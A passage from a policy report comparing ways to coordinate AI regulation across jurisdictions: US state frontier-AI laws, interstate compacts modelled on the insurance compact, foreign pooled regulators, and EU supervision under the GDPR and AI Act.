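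Opponents could also argue that the burden is too great. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* preserved the balancing test, and judges may find it easier to weigh costs against physical safety than against a moral objection. A developer's case would be strongest if several states imposed requirements that it could not meet at the same time. That is hard to show when three statutes are nearly identical, so copying gives state laws some protection in court as well as making them easier to follow.

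### Uniform acts that spread and uniform acts that failed

New York and Illinois borrowed a law that California had already passed. States can also plan for uniformity from the start. Since 1892 the Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, has drafted statutes for every state to enact in the same words. No state has to enact them, and the results vary widely.

| Uniform act | Published | States that enacted it |
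|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code | 1952 | All 50, though Louisiana left out the part on sales |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | 1999 | 49, all except New York |
| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act | 1999 | 2: Virginia and Maryland |
| Uniform Personal Data Protection Act | 2021 | None by late 2025 |

States were slow to adopt the Uniform Commercial Code. Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953, but New York, the country's financial centre, spent several years studying it and found serious faults. The drafters revised the code in response, New York enacted it in 1962, and nearly every other state had done so by 1968. Many businesses buy in some deals and sell in others, so they gained more from one set of rules than from rules that favoured buyers or sellers.

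The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives electronic signatures and records the same legal effect as paper ones if the parties agree to deal electronically. Hardly anyone is worse off as a result. Congress also encouraged states to enact the act unchanged when it passed a federal law on electronic signatures in 2000. States could replace many of the federal rules by enacting the uniform act's official text. Before then, states could change the act as they liked, and California had made many changes.

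The failed act on computer information dealt mainly with software licences. Software companies were nearly always the licensors, and consumer groups, libraries, many state attorneys general and some large business customers thought the act favoured licensors. Iowa and a few other states passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that relied on it. The commission stopped promoting the act in 2003.

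The personal data act had a different problem, because it came after states had begun passing their own privacy laws. Many legislatures copied the general approach of Virginia's 2021 law instead. A legislator can present an enacted law as one that companies already follow, which is harder to do with an untried draft.

As a subject for a uniform act, frontier AI looks more like software licensing than commercial sales, because the same few companies will always bear the duties. Developers have accepted the common text so far, probably because it requires little more than the best of them already did. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency, since AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A uniform act with stricter duties would probably meet much more resistance, as the argument over audits in Illinois suggests.

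Other states may still copy the text. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety plans. A Republican introduced the Michigan bill, although Democratic governors signed all three laws passed so far.

### Insurance, shared drafts and rival models

Insurance regulators have spread an AI rule to more states than legislators have. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, made up of the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. It reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including bans on unfair discrimination. Under the bulletin, insurers are also expected to keep a written programme for managing their AI systems and to show regulators how they test those systems. By late 2025 about two dozen states and Washington, DC, had issued the bulletin, some with changes.

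A bulletin is easier to adopt than a statute because an insurance commissioner can usually issue it without the legislature, so most of the people who could block a statute cannot block it. It is also weaker, because it mainly explains how the regulator reads existing laws and a later commissioner can withdraw it. Colorado and New York have their own insurance rules on the subject, so even here the states do not all use the same text.

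James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, helped start the bipartisan Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group in 2023, and more than a hundred state legislators joined. They met to learn about AI and to agree on common definitions and approaches. Their discussions shaped similar bills on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, though the group did not issue an official uniform act.

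Those bills fared badly in Colorado, Virginia and Texas. Maroney's own bill passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 and 2025 but stalled in the House both times, after the governor, a fellow Democrat, objected. The sponsors agreed with one another, but that did little to change the views of governors, who had taken no part in the drafting.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators and private companies, promotes a different approach. One of its model bills would set up a state AI office and let companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules, much as Utah did in 2024. Another, the Right to Compute Act, resembles a law Montana passed in 2025. It would let a government restrict the lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly drawn to serve a compelling public interest.

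ALEC's model bills and the frontier AI laws could produce two groups of states with very different rules. Companies would not necessarily face contradictory duties, because Montana's law restrains the state government and does not stop a developer from publishing a safety plan for California. Montanans would benefit from California's rule whenever a company applied it everywhere, but would have less protection where a company could easily treat them differently.

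### How matching laws drift apart

States that enact identical laws can change them the following year. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that the other states do not have. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that the laws could add to fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

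Some of the changes will come from officials. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but only the legislature can change them. If California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ operations and the others did not, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would count as a frontier model only in California. New York's regulator can go further and consider new reporting or publication requirements without a new statute.

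A state that wants to correct a mistake in a shared text must either act alone or wait for the others. If California adopted OpenAI's proposal on training, its definition of an incident would no longer match New York's and Illinois's. The Uniform Commercial Code has had the same problem. Its sponsors published amendments to the part on sales in 2003, but no state enacted them, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011. The old text remained largely uniform but was out of date.

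Congress can encourage exact copying, as it did for electronic signatures and cars. Since 1977 federal law has let other states replace the national emission limits for cars with California's, but only if the limits they adopt are identical. A similar clause for AI would let states choose between a national rule and one alternative, so developers would face at most two sets of duties. But California would be writing the alternative for every state that preferred it, and the other states would have no vote on what it said.

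Even identical words can mean different things in different states, because each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law. The Uniform Commercial Code requires courts to aim for uniformity when they interpret it, but a court in one state does not have to follow another state's decisions. The wording can also differ between states. The Code's drafters could not agree on who besides the buyer may sue over a faulty product, so they gave states three versions to choose from. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" ten topics in its safety plan, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them, and a New York judge might decide that the extra words require more.

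Enforcement may differ more than interpretation. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and one who has few technical staff or is friendly towards the industry may never do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to discover violations. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office, and Illinois will collect similar fees, but SB 53 contains no such charge. New York's oversight of Californian companies may therefore be better funded than California's.

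The states that copied SB 53 will probably look to California for guidance on how to apply it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. California's first summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Until then, outsiders will have little basis for comparing how the three states enforce nearly identical wording.

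## Creating a joint regulator by agreement

From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois will all require reports of serious AI incidents under nearly identical laws, and each state will need staff who can understand the reports. The three states could instead give this one task to a shared office and keep their borders and the rest of their powers. American states usually do this through an interstate compact, a contract that each member enacts as law. The closest working model for AI is an office of about twenty staff that approves life insurance and similar products for 46 states.

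### How states form a compact

The officials who already oversee a field often write the first draft of the agreement. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) wrote the insurance compact as a model law, according to the Insurance Compact, the joint body that the agreement created.

The drafters of a compact have to decide what to fix permanently in its text. An amendment to the *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact*, the text that the states enacted for the Insurance Compact, takes effect only once every member has passed it, which is a severe form of the joint-decision trap. Its drafters expected insurance products to change, so they left definitions of "life insurance" and "annuity" out of the text and let the joint commission write them. The drafters of an AI compact would have the same reason to leave the computing threshold for frontier models to a commission.

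Each legislature then enacts the same text. A state that alters an important term has not accepted the contract the others agreed to. States can also make simpler copying mistakes. The Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 276* is a bill to join a compact for school psychologists, but its key sentence, as introduced, ratified a compact for teachers.

Compacts also set a minimum number of members. The insurance compact took legal effect once two states had joined, but its commission could not approve products until it had 26 members or members accounting for more than 40% of national premiums. Without this threshold, the states might have paid for an office that few insurers had reason to use. Supporters lobbied for three years before Alaska became the 26th member in May 2006, according to Insurance Journal's *States Promise Quicker Insurance Product Approvals Under New System* (2006).

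Some compacts also need the consent of Congress. The Constitution appears to require it for every agreement between states, but since 1893 the Supreme Court has applied the requirement only to agreements that could increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. In 1978 the court upheld a joint tax commission that Congress had never approved, partly because each state could reject the commission's rules and leave whenever it liked. An AI office that only tested models and collected reports would probably not need consent either, but a commission that could bind a state against its will would have a weaker case for operating without it.

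A state leaves the insurance compact by repealing the statute it joined under. Products the commission has already approved stay on sale there unless the state separately withdraws the approval. Some older compacts do not mention withdrawal, including the one New York and New Jersey used in 1953 to create a commission to fight crime in their shared port. When New Jersey decided to leave, New York sued to stop it. The Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey in 2023, about five years after the state's legislature voted to leave.

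### One approval for 46 states

An insurer can still seek approval from each state separately, or it can file the product once with the commission, where reviewers check it against a uniform standard for that type of policy. If the product is approved, the insurer can sell it in every member state where it has a licence.

The Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report* counts 15,770 products approved between June 2007 and December 2025. It estimates that these would have taken about 559,600 filings with individual states, or roughly 35 per product. Insurers might not have filed in some smaller states, so the number of filings saved is probably lower.

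The commission adopts its standards in two votes. A 14-member management committee must first approve a draft by two-thirds, or ten votes. The six member states with the largest insurance markets have permanent seats on the committee, so they can block a standard by voting together against it. The draft then needs two-thirds of the full membership, or 32 of 48 votes, with one vote each for the 46 member states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. The standard normally takes effect 90 days after adoption.

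Large states therefore have some protection in the committee and small ones in the full vote. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, written when Texas was considering whether to join, pointed to the state's seat on the committee. If three states formed an AI commission with one vote each and a two-thirds rule, New York and Illinois could outvote California on rules for companies based in California, so California would probably want something like the committee before joining.

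The commission now covers its costs with fees from insurers, but it borrowed from the NAIC between 2007 and 2012. It began repaying $2.7 million in 2020 and still owed about $1.5 million at the end of 2025. Its expenses that year were $3.6 million. An AI commission would be harder to fund through fees because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, while 291 insurers registered with the Insurance Compact in 2025. Losing one company's fees could leave the AI commission unable to cover its costs.

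Because insurers can file elsewhere, the commission also has a reason to keep them happy. This is tolerable for approving insurance policies, since the alternative is a state regulator. The same arrangement would work poorly for incident reports if developers could choose the office that asked the fewest questions.

### Opt-outs and absent states

A member state can opt out of a standard and stay in the compact, either by passing a law or through a regulation from its insurance department. To opt out by regulation, the department must notify the commission within ten business days of the standard's adoption and show that the standard would not reasonably protect the state's residents.

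Most disputes have been about long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes or help at home. Insurers set many early premiums too low and later asked for large increases. The compact lets a state reject all the long-term care standards when it joins, as North Dakota did in 2023. The Insurance Compact lists eight members outside the standards for individual long-term care policies, though Arizona, one of the eight, has since passed a law to opt in. States opt out of other standards less often, but Oregon rejected one for a type of annuity in 2025.

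South Carolina, whose officials had helped to create the interstate insurance compact, joined it in 2008 and left in May 2022. In December 2021 the commission's members had voted to keep a rule that let the commission approve increases of less than 15% in long-term care premiums. A new South Carolina law required the state's own insurance director to rule on every increase, so the legislature repealed the compact, making South Carolina the first state to leave, according to ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact* (2022).

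Membership has still grown. South Dakota became the 48th member in July 2024, according to the Insurance Compact's *2024 Annual Report*. California, Florida and New York have never joined, although InsuranceNewsNet's *North Dakota the 47th jurisdiction to join the interstate insurance compact* (2023) reported that New York had a bill to join. Together with South Carolina, these states have about a quarter of the country's population. Large states have less to gain because they can afford their own reviewers, and insurers will file with them anyway.

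An AI compact could work without Florida, but California and New York matter much more because so many developers are in California and so many of their business customers are in New York. If states joined in the same pattern as they did for insurance, those with the most expertise would stay out, leaving the compact to those with the least.

A second insurance compact, described in Ballotpedia's *Nonadmitted Insurance Interstate Agreement*, did not last. It dated from 2010 and shared the tax on certain specialised policies. Congress had consented to it, but Florida, Louisiana, South Dakota, Utah, Wyoming and Puerto Rico have left. Federal law already let a policyholder's home state collect the whole tax, so a state that expected to pay out more than it received had little reason to stay.

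### The policy that broke Colorado law

In January 2014 Martin Fisher bought a $500,000 life insurance policy from Amica in Colorado. The policy followed the commission's standard and excluded suicide in its first two years, but a Colorado statute allowed such an exclusion for only one year. Fisher died by suicide after about fourteen months, and Amica refused to pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz.

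In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court agreed with Wertz that the legislature could not give an outside commission the power to override a state statute when Congress had not approved the compact. Amica argued that Colorado could have opted out of the standard. The court replied that an opt-out applies only to the future, so a standard could displace the statute until legislators acted. Colorado's insurance commissioner had a vote on the commission, but this did not change the court's conclusion.

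Consent from Congress would have changed the result, because it turns a compact into federal law, which overrides state statutes. The Insurance Compact's commission argued in *Position Statement 1-2022* (2022) that Congress had given implied consent in 2006 when it let Washington, DC, join. NCOIL (2022), an organisation of state legislators who work on insurance, considered a resolution on the same point.

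The argument is weak because the 2006 law does not mention consent for any state. The law, reproduced in *D.C. Code § 31-1391* (2006), authorises the District of Columbia to join such a compact and to delegate power to its commission. Congress has a special role in the District's laws, so it may have meant only to let the District join.

The commission also fixed the immediate problem by changing its standards to allow shorter exclusion periods where state law requires them. Two insurers' associations objected that exceptions for individual states would raise costs and weaken uniformity, according to the Insurance Compact's *Recommendation of Draft Amendments to Address Colorado Statutory Conflict with Suicide Exclusion* (2022).

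An AI commission could face the same objection if its rules were weaker than a member's statute. Its founders could ask Congress for explicit consent, but the veto players who have blocked national AI laws could then block that too. They could also let stricter state statutes prevail, which would make the rules less uniform but keep the commission out of court.

### The sales-tax agreement the largest states refused

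The Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement also has a joint board, but it requires much more of its members. States wrote it after the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that they could not make a distant seller collect their sales tax. One reason for the ruling was the burden that thousands of local tax rules would put on a mail-order company. The states hoped that simpler rules would persuade Congress or the court to lift the restriction.

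The agreement took effect in October 2005, after states with at least 20% of the combined population of all sales-tax states had joined. Members keep their own tax rates but must rewrite their laws to use common definitions of goods such as clothing and candy. The joint board checks whether they have done so and can penalise a state that has not. Twenty-four states belong, including Tennessee as an associate member, but none of the six most populous states has joined.

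Joining would have forced some states to change popular or profitable rules. New York exempts items of clothing that cost less than $110, but the agreement generally forbids such price limits. In Texas, much local sales tax goes to the seller's town, whereas the agreement usually assigns it to the buyer's location, so towns with large warehouses or company headquarters stood to lose a lot of revenue.

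In a 2018 case about South Dakota, the Supreme Court overturned its earlier decision. The court mentioned South Dakota's membership of the agreement as one sign that the state's tax did not burden sellers too heavily. States outside the agreement soon began to tax distant sellers too, so California and Texas got most of the benefit without changing their definitions.

The insurance compact spread further partly because a state could accept the commission's approvals without rewriting most of its insurance code. States considering an AI compact would probably find a common incident report similarly easy to accept, but they would find it much harder to agree on one definition of unfair discrimination by a hiring tool.

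### Germany's gambling authority

Other federations have tried to pool regulation. In Germany, gambling law belongs to the sixteen states, which struggled to control websites that anyone in the country could use. Under a 2012 treaty, one state's office issued each type of licence on behalf of all the states, while a committee of sixteen officials made the decisions by a two-thirds vote.

Bavaria's constitutional court ruled in September 2015 that the committee was constitutional. A few weeks later, Hesse's highest administrative court found it unconstitutional because officials from other states could dictate a decision to Hesse without answering to its voters or parliament.

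The states also disagreed about policy. Schleswig-Holstein had issued its own online casino licences when the other states wanted to keep such games illegal. The states settled much of this in a new treaty that took effect in July 2021. All 16 ratified it, although only 13 ratifications were needed. The treaty legalised online poker and slot machines under strict conditions, but let each state decide on online roulette and similar table games.

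The new treaty also created a joint authority in Halle, Saxony-Anhalt, which took over all its duties in January 2023. It licenses online betting, poker and slot machines for the whole country and acts against illegal sites. Each state has a seat on the council that oversees it. The authority also runs a central database that normally limits a player's deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed sites. No state could have enforced that limit alone, because a player could have opened another account with a company licensed elsewhere.

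Updating the authority's powers is slow because all sixteen states must approve any change to the treaty. In March 2025 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the treaty did not let the authority order ordinary internet providers to block illegal gambling sites, and the authority could not close this gap itself.

### Australia gives the power away

In 1990, Australia's High Court ruled that the federal parliament could not make laws on how companies are formed. The federal government and the states then built a joint scheme in which each state adopted the same federal text as its own law, and a federal regulator and federal courts applied it. The states eventually referred company law to the federal parliament instead.

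Two High Court decisions broke the scheme. In 1999 the court ruled that states could not give federal courts the power to hear cases under state law. A year later, another decision raised doubts about whether federal officials could prosecute offences under state laws. Companies were left unsure who could enforce the rules they had followed for a decade.

Australia's constitution lets states refer a subject to the national parliament, and in 2001 all six did so for company law. Some states feared that the national government would use the referral to rewrite labour law, so they excluded industrial relations from it. They also set the referral to expire after five years, though they have since extended it repeatedly. The exclusion protected them less than they had hoped, because in 2006 the High Court let the national parliament regulate most companies' industrial relations under a power it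 already had.

Australia therefore got one law and one regulator, but the states had to give up more than members of a compact do. A court decision had made the existing scheme unworkable, and the states could not have restored it by refusing to act. American states face no such pressure over AI at present.

### Canada abandons one regulator and keeps thirteen

Each of Canada's ten provinces and three territories has its own securities regulator, which oversees companies that raise money from investors. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a proposed national securities law went too far into provincial matters. The national government then planned a voluntary joint regulator with Ontario and British Columbia, and several smaller provinces and Yukon later signed up.

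Quebec and Alberta refused to join. Quebec has its own legal tradition and financial sector, while Alberta wanted a regulator that understood its oil and gas companies. Quebec also challenged the plan and won in its court of appeal in 2017. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2018. It found that the provincial legislatures would stay free to reject or change the shared law, so the plan did not take away their authority.

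The courts had upheld the plan, but the governments behind it stopped work in 2021 without opening the regulator. The earlier legal fight had taken years, and without Quebec and Alberta the regulator would not have covered the whole country.

Meanwhile the provinces had built a simpler system, the passport, which began in 2008. A company usually deals with the regulator in its home province, and the other provinces accept that regulator's decision automatically. Ontario, which has the largest financial centre, never joined because it preferred a single regulator, but the other provinces accept its decisions anyway. A passport needs no new agency and leaves every regulator in place, so officials have much less reason to resist it.

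| Arrangement | What members had to do | Who resisted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US insurance compact | Accept a commission's approvals | California, Florida and New York; later South Carolina | Working since 2007, with 48 members |
| US sales-tax agreement | Rewrite their tax laws | Most large states | In force since 2005, with 24 members |
| German gambling authority | Ratify a treaty and fund an office | States with different gambling policies | All sixteen states joined |
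| Australian company law | Refer the subject to the national parliament | States worried about labour law | In force since 2001 |
| Canadian joint securities regulator | Pass a shared law and give up their own regulator | Quebec and Alberta | Abandoned in 2021 |
| Canadian passport | Accept one another's decisions | Ontario | Working since 2008 |

### No AI compact yet

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have enacted an interstate compact on AI regulation, and there is no sign that legislators have agreed on a draft.

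Some proposals use the word "compact" more loosely. The Regulatory Review's essay *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, proposes a division of work between Congress and the states, not a contract between states. The federal government would handle matters such as defence and cybersecurity, while the states would stay in charge of local effects such as data centres' use of water and electricity.

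States have acted together in other ways. In September 2026, 23 of them called on Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI urges more states to align their laws with those of California, New York and Illinois. Either course is quicker than a compact, which may explain why nobody has drafted a compact. The insurance commission reviewed its first product about four years after the lobbying began, and the AI industry could look very different after a similar wait.

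Uncertainty in Congress is another obstacle, because a state has little reason to spend years building an office that Congress could make redundant. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on much of what states would be most likely to regulate jointly.

### Which AI tasks to pool

Testing frontier models is the easiest task to share, because every member can use the results without giving up any power. A joint laboratory could therefore begin with two or three states and publish its findings without binding anyone. It would still need access to the models, which developers might grant voluntarily, but reliable access would require each member to mandate it by law.

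Incident reports suit a joint office almost as well. A developer would send one report instead of three, and staff who saw every report could spot a pattern that no single state would notice. Secrecy is the main difficulty, because California limits who can read some of the reports. The insurance compact deals with this by requiring state commissioners to share relevant records with the commission even if state law would otherwise forbid it, and the records stay confidential afterwards.

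Licensing auditors is closest to what the insurance commission already does. If Illinois and California each set their own entry test for auditors, a firm working in both states will have to pass both. A joint licence would solve this, but so would a passport, under which Illinois accepted auditors registered in California. The states could try the passport first and create a shared office only if one of them turned out to license careless firms.

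The clauses that Morrison Foerster describes in the three frontier laws accept only federal standards as a substitute for the state's own. Each legislature would have to amend its law to also accept standards from a commission created by states.

Other tasks are a poor fit for a joint regulator. States have different values, so they disagree about how strict the rules on hiring tools or children's chatbots should be, and members would probably opt out of any standard they disliked. Lawsuits against companies are also better left to state attorneys general, who answer to local voters and can act without asking other states. The insurance compact explicitly preserves their authority.

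A joint commission would also struggle to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Two rounds of voting and a 90-day wait are reasonable for an insurance standard, but too slow to stop a model that is already attacking other companies' computers. The members could give the commission's director emergency powers, but states that hesitate to share authority over premium increases are unlikely to let one official shut down a product in every member state.

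### Who can overrule a joint regulator

A state's residents cannot vote out a joint commission and can only put pressure on their own state's representative, who may have been outvoted. Hesse's court made this objection to the German committee, and Colorado's court made a related one about the power to change statutes.

The insurance compact has several checks on its commission. A state can replace its representative, opt out of a standard or leave. Before the commission adopts a standard, it must notify the relevant committees in every member's legislature and consult a committee of state legislators, though none of these committees can veto it. The commission has an advisory committee of consumer representatives and another for the industry, and it sends governors and legislatures a yearly report with an independent audit.

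Anyone can challenge a rule in court within 30 days of its adoption. The case must be filed where the commission has its main office, and the judges must uphold the rule if it is a reasonable use of the commission's authority. If an AI commission copied these provisions and adopted a weak rule on incident reports in March 2029, an Iowa resident harmed by an unreported incident that summer would be too late to challenge the rule. Even a timely challenge would have required travelling to another state.

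An insurer can appeal to a review panel if the commission rejects its product, and can then go to court, but the compact has no matching appeal for a customer who thinks the commission approved a bad product. Customers can still sue an insurer in their own state's courts, for example for breach of contract, and ask their attorney general to act under consumer protection law.

State laws on public records also do not apply to the commission, which sets its own rules on what outsiders can see. An AI commission would need even more secrecy, since an incident report might explain how to attack a system. That makes independent checks more important. The members could, for instance, let each state's auditor inspect the commission's files under the same confidentiality rules, and let residents challenge its decisions in their home courts. Courts might then interpret the same rule differently, but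 residents would have a realistic way to contest decisions by officials they did not elect.

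## Letting one authority act for all: the European Union

The EU has tried two ways of supervising a company that serves people in all its member countries. Its data protection law relies on a lead regulator, normally the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base. Its newer laws on large platforms and AI models rely on the European Commission. OpenAI comes under both systems. It moved its European operations to a Dublin company in February 2024, and Italy's data protection authority, which had banned ChatGPT in 2023, later passed its file on OpenAI to the Irish authority. The Commission supervises OpenAI's models.

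### One complaint about Facebook

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. Like Canada's passport for securities, it lets a company deal mainly with one regulator, but under the GDPR the other regulators can object before a decision becomes final.

An Austrian Facebook user complained on the first day, with the help of noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. Facebook had told users to accept new terms or stop using the service. It argued that those terms were a contract and that it had to use people's data for targeted advertising to fulfil that contract.

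1. **May 2018.** The user complained to Austria's authority, which passed the case to Ireland because Facebook has its EU headquarters in Dublin.
2. **October 2021.** Ireland's Data Protection Commission sent the other authorities a draft decision. It accepted the contract argument but proposed a fine of €28–36 million because Facebook had not explained clearly what it was doing.
3. **The following weeks.** The other authorities had four weeks to object. Ten of the 47 did so. (Germany alone has more than a dozen authorities, which is why there are more of them than countries.)
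4. **5 December 2022.** Ireland and the objectors could not agree, so the European Data Protection Board, on which each country has one vote, settled the dispute. It rejected the contract argument and told Ireland to raise the fine.
5. **31 December 2022.** Ireland issued the final decision, with a fine of €210 million and three months for Facebook to comply.

The case took 55 months, 40 of them before Ireland produced a draft, so disagreement between countries accounts for only about a quarter of the time. The Board can settle a dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its first deadline, so one country cannot block a decision indefinitely as it could under a unanimity rule.

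Facebook's owner, Meta, continued the practice after the decision, switching to a different legal justification in April 2023. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used an emergency procedure that July to ban the advertising within Norway for three months. In October the Board extended the ban to the other countries that apply the GDPR. Meta then began asking users to either consent or pay for a subscription, more than five years after the complaint.

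### Ireland's caseload

Many of the largest technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so a large share of the important cases end up there. In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that Ireland had left 98% of its major cross-border cases unresolved.

The Irish authority replied that by the end of 2021 it had handled 969 cross-border complaints as lead regulator and had concluded about 65% of them. Both sides' figures could be right, because the campaigners counted big cases that needed a decision, while the authority counted every complaint, including those it settled by persuading a company to delete an account or hand over someone's data. The authority also argued that big cases are slow because companies have a right to defend themselves and often go to court.

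By 2025 Ireland had imposed fines of more than €4 billion, far more than any other country, although it had collected little of the money because companies appealed. The total was that high partly because of its counterparts. Ireland proposed no fine in a case about Meta's data transfers to the United States, but the Board made it impose one, which came to €1.2 billion. Ireland also proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million and ended up imposing €225 million.

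These cases suggest that Ireland was lenient as well as overloaded, and its economy depends heavily on the companies it supervises. But it can act quickly. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from training its AI model Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

EU Regulation 2025/2518, adopted in November 2025, tries to speed up these cases. It gives a lead regulator 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complicated cases. The lead regulator must also share its view of the main issues early, so that other regulators can disagree before it has spent years on the wrong question. Even with the full extension, the Facebook draft would have been due about a year earlier than it came. The new deadlines apply only from April 2027, so nobody knows yet whether regulators will meet them. The law doesn't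 change how the lead regulator is chosen, and companies can still influence that choice by deciding where to put their headquarters.

### Why the Commission got the largest platforms

When the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, it planned to keep the lead-regulator model, in which a platform's home country supervises it. The Commission would step in if a serious problem continued. Some governments, notably France, wanted more power for the countries where a platform's users live, while Ireland and several others defended the home country's role. In November 2021 the governments compromised by agreeing that the Commission would supervise the largest platforms itself.

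Under the final law, only the Commission can enforce the extra duties of very large platforms and search engines. It shares enforcement of their ordinary duties with the home country, which can act if the Commission has not opened a case. Smaller platforms remain under their home country's supervision. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover, and it charges the largest platforms a fee that pays for their supervision.

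Experience with data protection clearly influenced this choice. The governments made the change when criticism of Ireland was at its height, and members of the European Parliament cited the Irish backlog in arguing for central enforcement. There were probably other reasons. The Commission had enforced competition law directly for decades and had recently fined Google more than €8 billion in three cases. Both camps could also accept central enforcement, since France did not want Ireland in charge and Ireland did not want 26 other countries regulating companies in Dublin.

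Central supervision has not been especially fast. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The Facebook complaint took more than twice as long, but the comparison is weak because the two cases concerned different laws.

The Commission also has political interests. It negotiates trade deals and proposes laws as well as enforcing them, whereas EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of governments. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed a competition fine against Google for several days because its trade commissioner was worried about American tariffs. The Commission may hesitate to upset the government of a company's home country, just as Ireland may hesitate to upset a company that employs many people there.

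### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides supervision between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. National authorities supervise most of the systems that people use, such as hiring tools.

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how each model works and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year.

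Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. This rule can therefore be much harsher on small developers, though the Commission does not have to impose the maximum.

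The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is probably enough to test a handful of frontier models, since a single test serves all 27 countries. The unit would struggle to also supervise the many products built on those models, a task the EU added in July.

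### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They were trying to finish before 2 August, when strict rules for "high-risk" AI, such as hiring tools, were due to apply. Many people thought companies could not be ready by then. The package postponed many of those rules to December 2027 and moved more supervision to the AI Office.

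The original Act already put a system under the AI Office if the same company had built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, makes this power exclusive and extends it in three ways:

- It covers a system and a model built by different companies in the same group, so a developer cannot avoid the AI Office by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary.
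- It covers any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever built the model.
- It covers the use of these systems by companies in the same group as the one that built them. Other deployers stay under national supervision.

The law makes exceptions for products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, and for AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It also exempts certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

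| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside Instagram | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a Spanish company builds on OpenAI's model | Spain for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| A Spanish employer that uses ChatGPT to sort applications | Spain |
| A medical device that contains its maker's own model | National authorities |

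This division depends on who built the system, regardless of where it causes harm. Two identical hiring tools can have different supervisors if a model developer made one and a customer of that developer made the other. During the negotiations, the German government objected that responsibility would depend on the model's developer rather than the system's risk.

The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff when it supervises these systems, but only at premises inside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California, where the office must rely on requests for information and the threat of fines. The office must notify a country's authority before taking a system off that country's market. It can also reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules, a narrower power than charging the yearly fee under the Digital Services Act.

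ChatGPT now comes under two EU laws that the Commission enforces, and the Omnibus tries to keep them from conflicting. For an AI system that is also a very large platform or search engine, the starting point is the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. According to the introduction to the Omnibus, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from open-ended investigations, but it weakens one of the main arguments for a single supervisor.

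### Which governments objected

In February 2026, 21 governments commented on a draft of the Omnibus. Many of them disliked losing the work, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

| Government | Objection or request | Final law |
|---|---|---|
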